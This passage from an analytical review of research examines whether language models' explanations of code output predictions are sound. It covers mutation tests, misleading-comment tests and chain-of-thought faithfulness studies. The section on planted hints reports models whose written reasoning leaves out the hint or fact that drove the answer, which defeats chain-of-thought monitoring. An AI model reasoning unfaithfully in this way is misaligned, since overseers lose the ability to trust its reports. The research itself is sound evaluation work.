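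Contamination could explain the high accuracy more easily than the low share of flawed explanations. A model that had only memorised the output would still have to describe the run, and an invented description would often contain a mistake. The readers found a mistake in only one reply from each model. But memorisation could also help with the description, because people discuss LeetCode solutions online, and it is easier to write a correct account of a short program if you already know what it returns.

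### Explanations written after the answer

The prompt asked the models to complete the assertion and explain their reasoning, and most models answered before explaining. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska print replies from seven of the nine models. In these, Llama3.2, Mistral, CodeGemma, GraniteCode and GPT-5.2 answer first, while SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder reason first.

When a model gives its answer before its explanation, as Mistral did on isAcronym, the explanation cannot have produced the answer. For these replies, the labels therefore apply only to the model's justification. A flawed justification doesn't show that the model guessed, although the study calls these cases guesses.

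Whether a model reasons before or after answering may also have affected the figures. Among the six small models, the two that reason first have the highest accuracy (48% and 63%) and the lowest flawed shares (16% and 10%). The four that answer first were right on 33% to 39% of programs, with flawed shares of 43% to 55%. Written steps can only help a model find an answer if they come before it, so part of this gap may come from the format of the replies rather than from how well the models understand code. We can't tell from this study, because the models also differ in training (SemCoder's developers trained it to narrate execution) and no model answered in both orders. GPT-5.2 did well despite answering first, but it can reason in hidden text before it replies, so the order of its visible text matters less.

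### Correct answers after feedback

Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps most when there are few possible answers. On a yes/no question, it reveals the answer, as it did for GraniteCode on isAcronym. It can also help with numbers, because a model that was off by one can try the neighbouring values. Each extra attempt gives the model another chance to reach the right output through flawed reasoning, as does each of 256 attempts at a mathematics problem.

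Feedback also makes some of the accuracy figures higher than they would be in use. About 40 of GPT-5.2's 467 correct answers were sound answers that came only after feedback, so its first-attempt accuracy was about 89%, compared with 97.5% with feedback. A programmer who asks about unfamiliar code gets the first attempt, because telling the model that it is wrong requires already knowing something about the right output.

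Some of the corrections were real. GPT-5.2 had to find the largest product of any group of numbers from −4, −5 and −4. It first answered 80, the product of all three with the wrong sign. After feedback, it went through the groups by size and correctly answered 20.

Llama3.2's correction was different. The function numberOfPoints counts the whole-number points that parked cars cover on a line. One car covers 1 to 3 and the other 5 to 8, so the function returns 7. Llama3.2 first answered 8. After feedback it answered 7, but its explanation listed only six points: 1 and 2 for the first car, and 5, 6, 7 and 8 for the second. The code uses `range(start, end + 1)` so that the loop includes the last point, but Llama3.2 included it only for the second car. Its account of the data flow is wrong and doesn't lead to its answer.

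Orvalho and Kwiatkowska nevertheless include this reply among the appendix's three examples of sound reasoning after feedback. Another of the three is GraniteCode's second reply on isAcronym, which gets the first letters wrong. Both replies should count as flawed under the study's own definition.

Three hand-picked examples can't show how often the readers made this mistake, though authors usually pick clear cases to print. It is possible to work out how much it could matter. If every reply labelled as sound after feedback were really flawed, the flawed shares would rise as follows:

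| Model | Published flawed share | If all sound labels after feedback were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2 | 55.1% | 74% |
| GraniteCode | 43.1% | 57% |
| CodeGemma | 44.7% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 10.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 9% |

The right-hand column is an extreme case, and GPT-5.2's corrected product shows that at least one of these labels is right. The broad pattern would still hold, with GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-Coder far below the weaker models.

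The labels for first attempts may contain similar mistakes. If the readers overlooked a flaw in 1% of the first-attempt GPT-5.2 replies they labelled sound, its flawed share would be about 1.1%, five times the published figure. The only labelling mistakes in the printed examples are flawed replies marked as sound, which suggests that the published shares are more likely too low than too high. The readers may also have marked some harmless slips as flaws, but the two flawed replies in the appendix, both about isAcronym, are clear cases. SemCoder's figure is the easiest to interpret because the model had one attempt and reasoned before it answered.

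### A study that read only the wrong answers

A larger study of the same task did not examine the explanations behind correct answers. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. They used 164 programs from HumanEval+, a collection of short programming tasks, and 263 from the medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench. Each program had twelve inputs, of which five were ordinary, five were edge cases such as empty lists or very large numbers, and two were invalid and made the program raise an error. The four models made 20,496 predictions in total.

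Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the collection and the type of input. The models failed on about 6% of ordinary inputs and 11% of edge cases. Three authors then read the reasoning behind each failure and recorded the statement where it first departed from the real run, along with the broader reason it went wrong. They sorted these reasons into nine types. The counts below are totals for all four models on ordinary inputs and edge cases.

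| Type of error | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Gemini works out 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 | 670 |
| Indexing | Claude steps through a range that is actually empty | 127 |
| Misreporting the final output | Gemini reaches "aaayyyaba" but reports "aaayyyaab" | 116 |
| Skipping statements | Gemini leaves out updates inside a loop | 113 |
| Lack of fact verification | Claude doesn't check whether 2639 is prime (it is 7 × 13 × 29) | 99 |
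| Misreading the input | A model gets the length of the input wrong | 97 |
| Control flow | Gemini misjudges the condition of an if statement | 89 |
| Misevaluating built-in functions | Claude gives a wrong value for an MD5 hash | 55 |
| Hallucination | Gemini claims that a slow program would exceed a time limit | 34 |

Nearly half of the errors are computation errors. The 116 misreported outputs, about 8% of the total, resemble the cases in the Novel Operator Test where a correct chain of reasoning is followed by a wrong answer.

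Abdollahi and colleagues chose to read the explanations behind wrong predictions because a wrong output probably reflects a flaw in the reasoning. The models made 1,716 wrong predictions, which leaves about 18,780 correct ones whose explanations nobody read. If 0.2% of the correct predictions came from flawed reasoning, there would be about 38 such cases, while 10% would mean almost 1,900, more than all the failures in the study. The data are compatible with either figure, so they can't show how often flawed reasoning led to a correct prediction.

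Many of the errors in the table could also occur behind a correct answer. Gemini once counted a list of 50 a's and 50 b's as 48 of each, and its prediction was wrong because the answer depended on the exact counts. If the program had only checked whether both letters occur equally often, the result would have been the same for either count, and the miscount would have gone unnoticed. Flawed reasoning could also go unnoticed in the roughly 3,400 predictions on invalid inputs, where a model only had to recognise that the input was invalid and could do so for the wrong reason.

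### Correcting the arithmetic with a tool

Since computation errors were so common, Abdollahi and colleagues tested on a sample of 439 whether running the calculations in Python would help. For each error, they found the calculation the model got wrong, wrote it as a line of Python and ran it. They then gave the model the correct part of its reasoning and the computed result, and asked it to finish. This corrected about 58% of the errors, leaving 181. All four models improved by similar proportions. For example, DeepSeek-R1's errors fell from 155 to 57, and o4-mini's from 71 to 32.

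The remaining errors had several causes. Some models didn't properly use the number they were given. Some reasoning contained a second mistake, such as a mishandled loop, that the right number could not fix. In other cases, the model made a new mistake while revising.

In practice, the method might correct fewer than 58% of errors. A person had to know that the answer was wrong, find the faulty step and write the calculation by hand. A model working alone would have to detect when it needs the tool, and a model that calculates 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 as 9 may not check the result. There was also no comparison group that received the correct part of the reasoning without the computed number. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a second attempt that started at the right place, especially as several models in the Oxford study corrected themselves after being told only that they were wrong.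 If a line of the program can be run, the whole program often can be too, which makes the prediction unnecessary. A tool like this would be most useful for code that can run only in part because it depends on missing files or hardware.

### Readings from 2026

In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined complete chains of thought for four coding tasks, including output prediction. The chains came from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025, and a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it. Three other language models judged each chain three times as valid or invalid, and two people decided the cases where the judges' combined confidence was 0.8 or lower. Across the four tasks, 15% of the larger model's chains and 40% of the smaller model's were invalid.

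These percentages cover correct and incorrect answers together, so they are not flawed shares. "Invalid" is also a broader category than "flawed". A valid chain had to be consistent and make steady progress towards the solution, so a chain could fail for wandering even if it contained no mistake. Yin and colleagues found that the larger model's invalid chains averaged about 6,600 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 3,700 for valid ones. Some of this difference must come from the definition, because detours make a chain longer and can also make it invalid, so the difference alone doesn't show that length is a warning sign for flawed reasoning.

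Experts have read explanations from models released in 2026, but for a different task. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a function contains a security flaw. They used 64 pairs of real functions. One function in each pair had a use-after-free flaw, meaning it uses memory after releasing it, and the other was the repaired version. Two security experts then read the models' explanations.

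In one of the paper's examples, a model reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The function it examined removes an entry from a cache, releases the entry's memory if nothing else needs it, and then writes the entry's name to a log. The last step is the flaw, because the name may already be gone. The model correctly called the function vulnerable but blamed an earlier line. An outdated comment there describes a helper function as removing the entry, and the model wrongly took this to mean that the helper releases the memory. A developer who trusted the explanation would change the wrong line and leave the flaw in place.

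Hu and colleagues state that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but this figure is hard to derive from their detailed results. The experts found unverifiable claims in 19% to 34% of responses, depending on the model. Only Sonnet 5 often cited outside facts, such as entries in a public list of known flaws. It did so in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. Unverifiable claims and wrong outside facts together could affect up to about 61% of Sonnet 5's responses, but no more than 28% for any other model. These percentages also cover all responses, not just those with a correct verdict.

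GPT-5.5 was right on 60% of the functions and wrongly flagged 49% of the repaired ones, which implies that it flagged about 69% of the vulnerable ones. It named the right type of flaw for only 16% of the vulnerable functions, or less than a quarter of those it correctly flagged. The same calculation gives about 23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20% for Sonnet 5 and 5% for Gemma 4, a smaller open model. These figures could be somewhat too low, because the models may sometimes have described the right problem under a closely related label.

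More than three quarters of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct "vulnerable" verdicts missed the actual flaw, while the older GPT-5.2 had a flawed share of 0.2% on output prediction. The difference in tasks probably explains most of this gap. In output prediction, the model sees a complete short program, and misreading how it runs usually leads to a wrong output. In the security test, the models saw single functions without the surrounding code and answered yes or no. Their accuracy of 46% to 60% was close to chance.

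## Rewriting a program without changing what it does

Reading a model's explanations takes time and expertise, and an explanation written after the answer may have had no part in producing it. An easier test is to rewrite the program without changing what it does, which is called a semantics-preserving mutation, and check whether the model still gives the same answer. A model that follows the program's logic should, while one that relies on how the text looks may not. A computer can rewrite the programs and mark the answers, so the test can cover thousands of cases.

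### Five mutations of one short function

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska demonstrate their mutations on a function that adds up the even numbers in a list:

```
def f(nums):
    sum = 0               # the running total
    for n in nums:        # take each number in turn
        if n % 2 == 0:    # the number is even
            sum += n      # so add it to the total
        else:             # the number is odd
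            sum += 0      # so leave the total alone
    return sum
```

Here `n % 2` is the remainder when n is divided by 2, which is 0 for even numbers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4], the function returns 6, and it still does so after each of these changes:

| Mutation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming a variable | `sum` | `uoWIfiQc` |
| Mirroring a comparison | `n % 2 == 0` | `0 == n % 2` |
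| Swapping if and else | if n is even, add n; otherwise add 0 | if n is not even, add 0; otherwise add n |
| Turning a for loop into a while loop | `for n in nums` | `while i < len(nums)`, with a counter i that goes up by 1 each time |
| Partly unrolling a loop | the loop handles every item | the loop stops one or two items early, and copies of its body handle the rest |

Unrolling changes the text most. Applied to the while version of the function, it gives this:

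```
i = 0
while i < len(nums) - 1:
    n = nums[i]
    ...              # the same if-else as before
    i += 1
if len(nums) > i:
    n = nums[i]
    ...              # the same if-else again
    i += 1
```

For [1, 2, 3, 4], the loop now handles 1, 2 and 3, and the copy below it handles 4.

Some of these changes also make the program harder to follow. Renaming and mirroring add no steps to the run, but a while loop adds a counter that the model has to track, and unrolling nearly doubles the length of the loop code. Suppose a model understands a program perfectly but slips on 1% of steps. It would get 82% of 20-step runs right, but only 67% of 40-step runs. So if accuracy falls after a rewrite that lengthens the run, the model may just have had more chances to slip.

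### Two versions of the same result

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska applied one mutation at a time, produced at most two variants of each program per mutation, and checked that every variant still behaved like the original. Besides LiveCodeBench, they used CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions written by another language model.

In the May 2025 version of their paper, which covered only the six small models, no mutation changed any model's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points on either benchmark. They described accuracy as relatively stable. The current version has very different figures for unrolling:

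| Model | Version of the paper | Original LiveCodeBench programs | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | May 2025 | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | current | 62.6% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | current | 97.5% | 29–30% |
| Gemini-3 | current | 100% | 29–30% |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska now conclude that even the strongest models are fragile when a program's structure changes but its meaning stays the same.

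A difference in counting could explain most of this. The current tables give the share of distinct programs in the whole benchmark that a model got right. But unrolling requires a suitable loop, and some programs, such as the one-line version of isAcronym, have no loop statement. If these programs count as failures, no model can score higher than the share of programs that could be unrolled. The paper doesn't report that share, so this is an inference, but several of its figures fit a share of about 30%.

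GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 come from different companies, yet they get almost the same score on LiveCodeBench, and again on CRUXEval, at 23% to 24%. A common ceiling would produce this. Qwen2.5-Coder's result also fits. If 30% of the programs could be unrolled and the model did as well on those as on the rest, it would score 30% of 62.6%, or 18.8%, which is close to its actual score of 18.4%. All three models in the table lose about 70% of their correct answers. If the rewrite were really so confusing, it would probably hurt the weakest model most.

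Renaming works on nearly every program, so it should not hit such a ceiling. GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% on the original CRUXEval programs and 87.0% on the renamed ones.

The drop of 70 points is therefore weak evidence that strong models misunderstand unrolled loops. The same doubt applies to the mutations that need a for loop or an if-else statement. Either a count of the programs each mutation could change or the results for each program would resolve this doubt. Until then, the May figures seem a better guide to the small models, and the unrolling figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 are best left out of judgments about those two models.

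### When a success on any version counts

A model's accuracy can stay stable even when many of its answers change, because new correct answers can offset new errors. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska therefore also counted a program as solved if the model was right about the original or any of its variants. In the May version, this raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score on LiveCodeBench from 62.0% to 93.1% and SemCoder's from 48.0% to 84.6%. They took these rises as evidence that the models rely on syntax.

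A perfectly stable model would gain nothing from the variants, so the rises show that answers changed. Their size is harder to interpret, because extra attempts also raise a guesser's score, just as they do when a model gets 256 attempts at a mathematics problem. With two variants for each of the five mutations, a model gets up to 11 versions of a program, including the original. A model that tossed a coin on yes/no questions would be right at least once in 11 attempts 99.95% of the time. A model with only a one-in-ten chance on each version would still succeed on 69% of programs.

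Some answers might have changed even if the programs had not been rewritten, because most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves a little randomness in their choice of words. Giving each model the original program 11 times would have shown how much of the rise in scores came from chance. SemCoder's score rose the most even though it ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all of this randomness, so chance is unlikely to explain its result.

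Renaming shows how much can change beneath a steady total. SemCoder got 49% of the renamed programs right, compared with 48% of the originals. Yet it got 71.6% right in at least one form, so many of its successes came only after renaming. To end up with almost the same total, it must have lost nearly as many. Between about a fifth and a half of its original right answers turned wrong. (The range is wide because a program could have two renamed variants.)

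The same counts also support the idea that few programs could be unrolled. Adding the unrolled variants raised Qwen2.5-Coder's combined score by 5.6 points, compared with 20.9 for the renamed variants. Unrolling added the least for every model on both benchmarks, even though most models had about their normal accuracy on the unrolled programs.

*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) measures how often a model's correct answers become wrong when a circuit's code is rewritten without changing what the circuit does. Two small models wrote assertions, which are statements about how a circuit must behave, before and after such rewrites. Renaming raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's overall accuracy by 9.8 points, but 19.5% of the behaviours it had originally got right were now wrong. Adding redundant parentheses caused the most errors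 of this kind, affecting 27.0% of that model's correct behaviours and 21.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder's. The experiment can't show why parentheses matter so much. They may change how the model splits the text into tokens, or they may be unusual in the code it learned from.

### Messy code and misleading comments

Real code often has vague names, dead code and outdated comments. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how these affect output prediction. They altered all 800 CRUXEval functions and the 479 LiveCodeBench programs, and ran every altered program to check that it still worked. They tested 17 models that don't reason by default, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. *TREAT* (2025), a broader test of code models' reliability, has since adopted their alterations.

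Three changes affect only the structure of the code. One replaces every name with a generic one such as `Var_1`, another rewrites conditions in a roundabout way, and the third adds code that has no effect on the result. The other changes add false statements in English. Some are comments or print statements that plainly contradict the code, and others are plausible but wrong hints about the output.

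The detailed results below come from an earlier version of the paper by Lam and colleagues, which reports nearly the same overall averages as the final version. Each result is the average number of percentage points the 17 models lost when they answered directly, without a chain of thought.

| Change to the program | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Generic names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Roundabout conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 |
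| Useless code | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three together | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Misleading comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Misleading print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Plausible but wrong hint | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Names matter more on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval because LiveCodeBench functions have informative names, such as minPossibleSum, while every function in CRUXEval is called f. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17 points lower on LiveCodeBench without the names, probably because it had been using them as clues to what the programs do. Programmers do this too, and it usually works, but a misleading name can lead to a wrong answer.

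Unlike a harmless rewrite, a false comment contradicts the code. The program still returns the same value, but the model has to rely on the code rather than the comment to get it right. The drops of 12 to 16 points show that models often followed the comment. The outdated comment in the security test misled a model in the same way, in real code.

Across all the changes, the final version of the paper reports an average drop of 23.2% for direct answers and 13.8% with a chain of thought. These drops are relative, so a model that scored 60% would fall to about 46% when answering directly. In the earlier version, this average gives equal weight to the combined structural changes and the misleading text.

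Chains of thought helped most against wrong hints, reducing the average relative drop from 19.7% to 6.2%. They helped least against print statements containing false messages, reducing it only from 23.6% to 19.6%. A print statement is part of the program, so a model that works through the program line by line also processes the false message and may use it in its reasoning.

Telling models to ignore the comments helped only partly. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 got 92% of the unchanged LiveCodeBench programs right, 70% of those with misleading comments, and 82% of the latter when told to ignore the comments. When it answered directly, the instruction changed its accuracy by only two points.

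### Reasoning models and the wrong hint

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from early 2025, one of them at two levels of effort. On LiveCodeBench, the results were:

| Model | Original programs | All structural changes | Misleading comments | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | −0.6 | −12.3 | −19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | −0.2 | −5.6 | −28.4 |
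| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 |

The structural changes barely lowered these models' scores, even though each program combined new names, roundabout conditions and useless code. This is another reason to doubt that unrolling a loop lowers the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3, which are newer, by 70 points. However, CodeCrash didn't include unrolling, so the comparison is indirect.

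DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always kept to the right answer despite the wrong hints, but the hints misled o3-mini on many programs, and on more of them when it had more room to reason. At high effort, it lost 28.4 points while producing more than three times as much reasoning text as on the original programs. More reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model if it uses part of that reasoning to justify a false hint.

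QwQ-32B's rare failures show this. In one case reported by Lam and colleagues, the model correctly derived an output of −1, then encountered a comment that gave 12. It repeatedly tried and failed to find a way for 12 to be correct, and its text ended with more than 12,000 repetitions of "Hmm". Its reasoning exceeded 32,000 tokens on 4 of the 479 programs, each time using up its token budget on a contradiction that running the program would have resolved.

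### A replication on GPT-5.2

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) repeated the test on newer models with CRUXEval. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% on the original functions to about 76.4%, both after renaming and after a set of other meaning-preserving rewrites. Another frontier model's accuracy fell less. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 started much lower, at about 68%, and lost 6 to 7 points. Renaming lowered the tested models' accuracy by 4.3 points on average, so GPT-5.2's drop of 23 is unusual.

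This conflicts with the Oxford study, in which GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% on the original CRUXEval functions and 87.0% on the renamed ones. The two studies' scores already differ by 13 points on the original functions, so they must have set the model up differently. The Oxford study allowed up to five attempts with feedback, which can let the model correct errors caused by renaming. It also made up to two renamed variants of each function, and if success on either one counted, the score would hide some failures.

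GPT-5.2 may also have memorized answers, because CRUXEval has been public since early 2024. A model that recalls the output of a function it has seen could give wrong answers once the function's text changes. Memorization would explain why GPT-5.2 scored nearly perfectly on the original programs and much lower on the rewritten ones, but not why its score held steady in the Oxford study.

It is also odd that two quite different kinds of rewrite left GPT-5.2 at almost exactly the same score. This could be a coincidence, or a problem unrelated to understanding code, such as answers in a format the marking program didn't accept, could have made the model fail on a similar number of functions both times. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the two studies disagree, so it's too early to say how much renaming affects GPT-5.2.

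### Unstable answers and stable mistakes

A model that is right about a program and wrong about a harmless rewrite of it didn't necessarily guess the right answer. For example, SemCoder's failure on the renamed minPossibleSum doesn't make its trace of the original any less sound.

Some researchers have read stability as a sign of understanding. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites 2023 work by Ahmed and colleagues, whose models were still good at predicting missing code after renaming and reordering. This suggested that the models had learned something about the code's meaning. Stability is evidence against the simplest kind of pattern matching, recognising the exact text, but it is much weaker evidence that the reasoning behind each answer is sound.

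In the Oxford study, the models with the soundest explanations were the least stable by the any-version count. In the study's May version, SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder had flawed shares of 16% and 13%, and their scores rose by 36.5 and 31.1 points when a success on any version of a program counted. Mistral had a flawed share of 50%, but its score rose by only 12.7 points. Much of this stability came from repeated failures, since Mistral failed on about two thirds of the original programs and still failed on most of those after every rewrite.

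In CodeCrash's input prediction task, a model receives a program and an output and has to find any input that produces that output. False comments raised the average score for direct answers by about 4% in relative terms. Lam and colleagues explain that the comments encouraged models to skip parts of the program, and that a model can often find a working input without looking at every branch. So accuracy can stay level or even rise while the reasoning gets worse.

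A model can also make the same mistake on every version. Suppose it overlooks the condition in the even-numbers function and adds up the whole list. For the input [2, 4], it answers 6, which is correct. It will also answer 6 after renaming, mirroring, swapping, converting the loop and unrolling it, because none of these changes affects its mistake. A different input, such as [2, 3, 4], would expose the mistake, because the function returns 6 but the model would answer 9.

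## Altering the written reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it

A careful reader can tell whether a chain of thought is sound, but not whether the answer depended on it. Researchers test this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. For example, SemCoder's correct trace of minPossibleSum includes a statement that the loop never runs and ends with the answer 1. Suppose a researcher changes that statement to "the loop runs once". If SemCoder then answers 3, its answer depended on the statement. If it still answers 1, it either did not use the statement or detected the error.

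### Planting a hint

An early experiment of this kind changed the prompt instead of the written reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), but their chains of thought gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern.

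Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to reason by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

One objection is that these models could often have answered without a chain of thought. The chain may then only have justified an answer that was already settled, and a chain that the model needs might mention more of what influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical diagnoses that a model had less than a 1% chance of getting right without a chain. The study compared the model's answers with and without one fact about the patient. If a model is right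 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the right answers the model gave with it. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, but the chains almost never mentioned this influence.

So a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning and also on something the reasoning leaves out. None of these three experiments used programs, but a function's name or an old comment could plausibly likewise influence a code model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning.

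### Cutting the reasoning short

Deleting text tests the chain more directly, and there is evidence from code. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an open model whose reasoning users can switch off, on 866 Python tasks from three benchmarks. The tasks in HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro involve writing new functions, while those in BugsInPy involve repairing real bugs in open-source projects. The model first wrote a full reasoning trace for each task. The researchers then gave it only the beginning of that trace and had it write the program with its reasoning switched off. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the program passed the tests.

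| Part of the trace supplied | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro | BugsInPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 68.1 | 3.5 |
| First quarter | 72.0 | 67.9 | 6.8 |
| First half | 74.2 | 69.5 | 7.7 |
| First three quarters | 76.2 | 69.3 | 8.7 |
| All | 76.8 | 70.1 | 7.7 |

(The top row comes from separate runs, so small differences from the other rows mean little.)

Huang and colleagues found no statistically significant loss when they kept only the first half of a trace, and the same held for traces from three other models. The second half may still contribute on HumanEval Pro, where the whole trace adds only about 6 points and the first half alone adds about 3. The 2.6-point difference amounts to four tasks out of 164, too few for the study to distinguish from chance. On BugsInPy, the first quarter already provides most of the benefit. On MBPP Pro, even the full reasoning made no significant difference,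 so there was hardly any benefit to lose.

This experiment shows how much of a trace is enough to write a working program, but it can't show which parts the model used for its original answer, because the cut traces went to a new run with reasoning switched off. For three of the four models, a different model wrote the new program.

### Written steps matter more on harder questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and made them answer immediately. They also trained probes, small classifiers meant to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity. A separate language model read the written reasoning so far and judged whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

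The questions were multiple choice, with four options each. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the forced answers and the probes often matched the final answer from the start, long before the text indicated one, and the text continued as if the answer were still undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, early forced answers did little better than chance and improved as the chain went on. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

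Boppana and colleagues also measured the difference between the rates at which the probes and the text reader improved as the chain grew. A difference near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model settles on it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227, so a hard question does not guarantee an informative chain.

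How difficult a task is also depends on the model. The researchers ran the probes on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance even on MMLU and became high only in the second half of the chain. A strong model may therefore settle on a routine function before it writes any reasoning, while a weaker one needs the steps to write the same function. This is an extrapolation, because the study did not include coding tasks.

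### Changing one step at a time

Cutting a chain removes everything after the cut. To measure single steps, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in a step and made the model answer immediately afterwards. They measured how much this shifted the probability of the model's original final answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average of the two shifts.

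Suppose that, with the earlier steps intact, the probability of the original answer is 90% after the real step and 88% after the altered one. With the earlier steps altered too, the probabilities are 40% and 30%. The changes are 2 and 10 percentage points, which average 6, so the score is 0.06. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by half a percentage point or less on average.

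On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this standard, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super. All three are recent open models, so the result isn't limited to small or old ones. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were passages in which the model appeared to check its own work. The tests covered mathematics and some commonsense questions, but no code.

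The method probably exaggerates how many steps are useless, because the model has to answer immediately after the step being tested. In a ten-step calculation, a model forced to answer after step two may be unlikely to get the right answer whether or not step two is correct. Step two then scores low even if the other eight steps depend on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and may miss some causal paths. They also found that later steps score higher on average, which this problem would help to explain. A step also gets the same low score whether the model detects an altered number and ignores it or never used the number at all.

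Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy when it was asked again with the lower-scoring half of the steps deleted. This is limited evidence that those steps were unnecessary, since the remaining steps may still state their results. A better test was to train a smaller Nemotron model on chains with those steps removed. It learned to write 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732 and still got 88% right. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction to about 67%, or by about a third.) About a third of the text was therefore unnecessary, at least for this model.

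### Explanations that fail while the answer stands

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, tested explanations written after the answer. They had five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer first and then reason "step by step". They then lengthened each question by about a fifth with stray tokens, which they adjusted to disrupt the explanation without changing the answer. They used one language model to check that the question still meant the same, and another, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare the new explanation with the original.

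In one example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly gave the total as 16. When the question contained a stray "amps-bal", the model still answered 16, but its explanation counted Amps-bal as a fourth person with 2 balloons and reached 18. The output also mentioned the mismatch.

The next table covers questions that the models had answered correctly before the change. The percentages are averages over two sets of arithmetic word problems and one set of commonsense questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

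| Model | Right answer, sound explanation | Right answer, flawed explanation | Wrong answer | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 56.1% | 13.7% | 30.2% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 11.9% | 42.1% | 21% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.6% | 11.3% | 50.1% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 3.7% | 42.2% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 42.2% | 11.1% | 46.7% | 21% |

The answers were not very robust, despite the paper's title. For every model, the stray tokens made the answer wrong much more often than they damaged only the explanation. Adjusting the tokens also added little compared with using random ones. On one of the arithmetic sets, Llama-3-8B gave a right answer with a flawed explanation 10.0% of the time with random tokens and 14.7% with adjusted tokens.

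The results show that an explanation written after the answer can go wrong on its own, but not that reasoning written before the answer would, because an error there can carry over into the answer. Jiang and colleagues put the answer first to prevent this. That order made the task much harder, and the models got only 10% to 25% of the original multi-step arithmetic problems right.

### Dots, and traces from the wrong problem

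A more radical change is to replace the written reasoning with meaningless tokens. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that a model could use a string of dots in place of a readable chain of thought. A model does some computation for every token it processes, so even dots let it compute more before answering. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that a chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be meaningful. However, the model needed special training to use the dots, and the tasks were artificial puzzles.

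In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University changed the traces that models learn from. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, using traces from a standard search algorithm called A*. Each trace lists the cells A* considers and the cells it has finished with. A checker can replay a model's trace and reject it at the first illegal move, such as a step into a wall. The researchers trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the trace from a different one.

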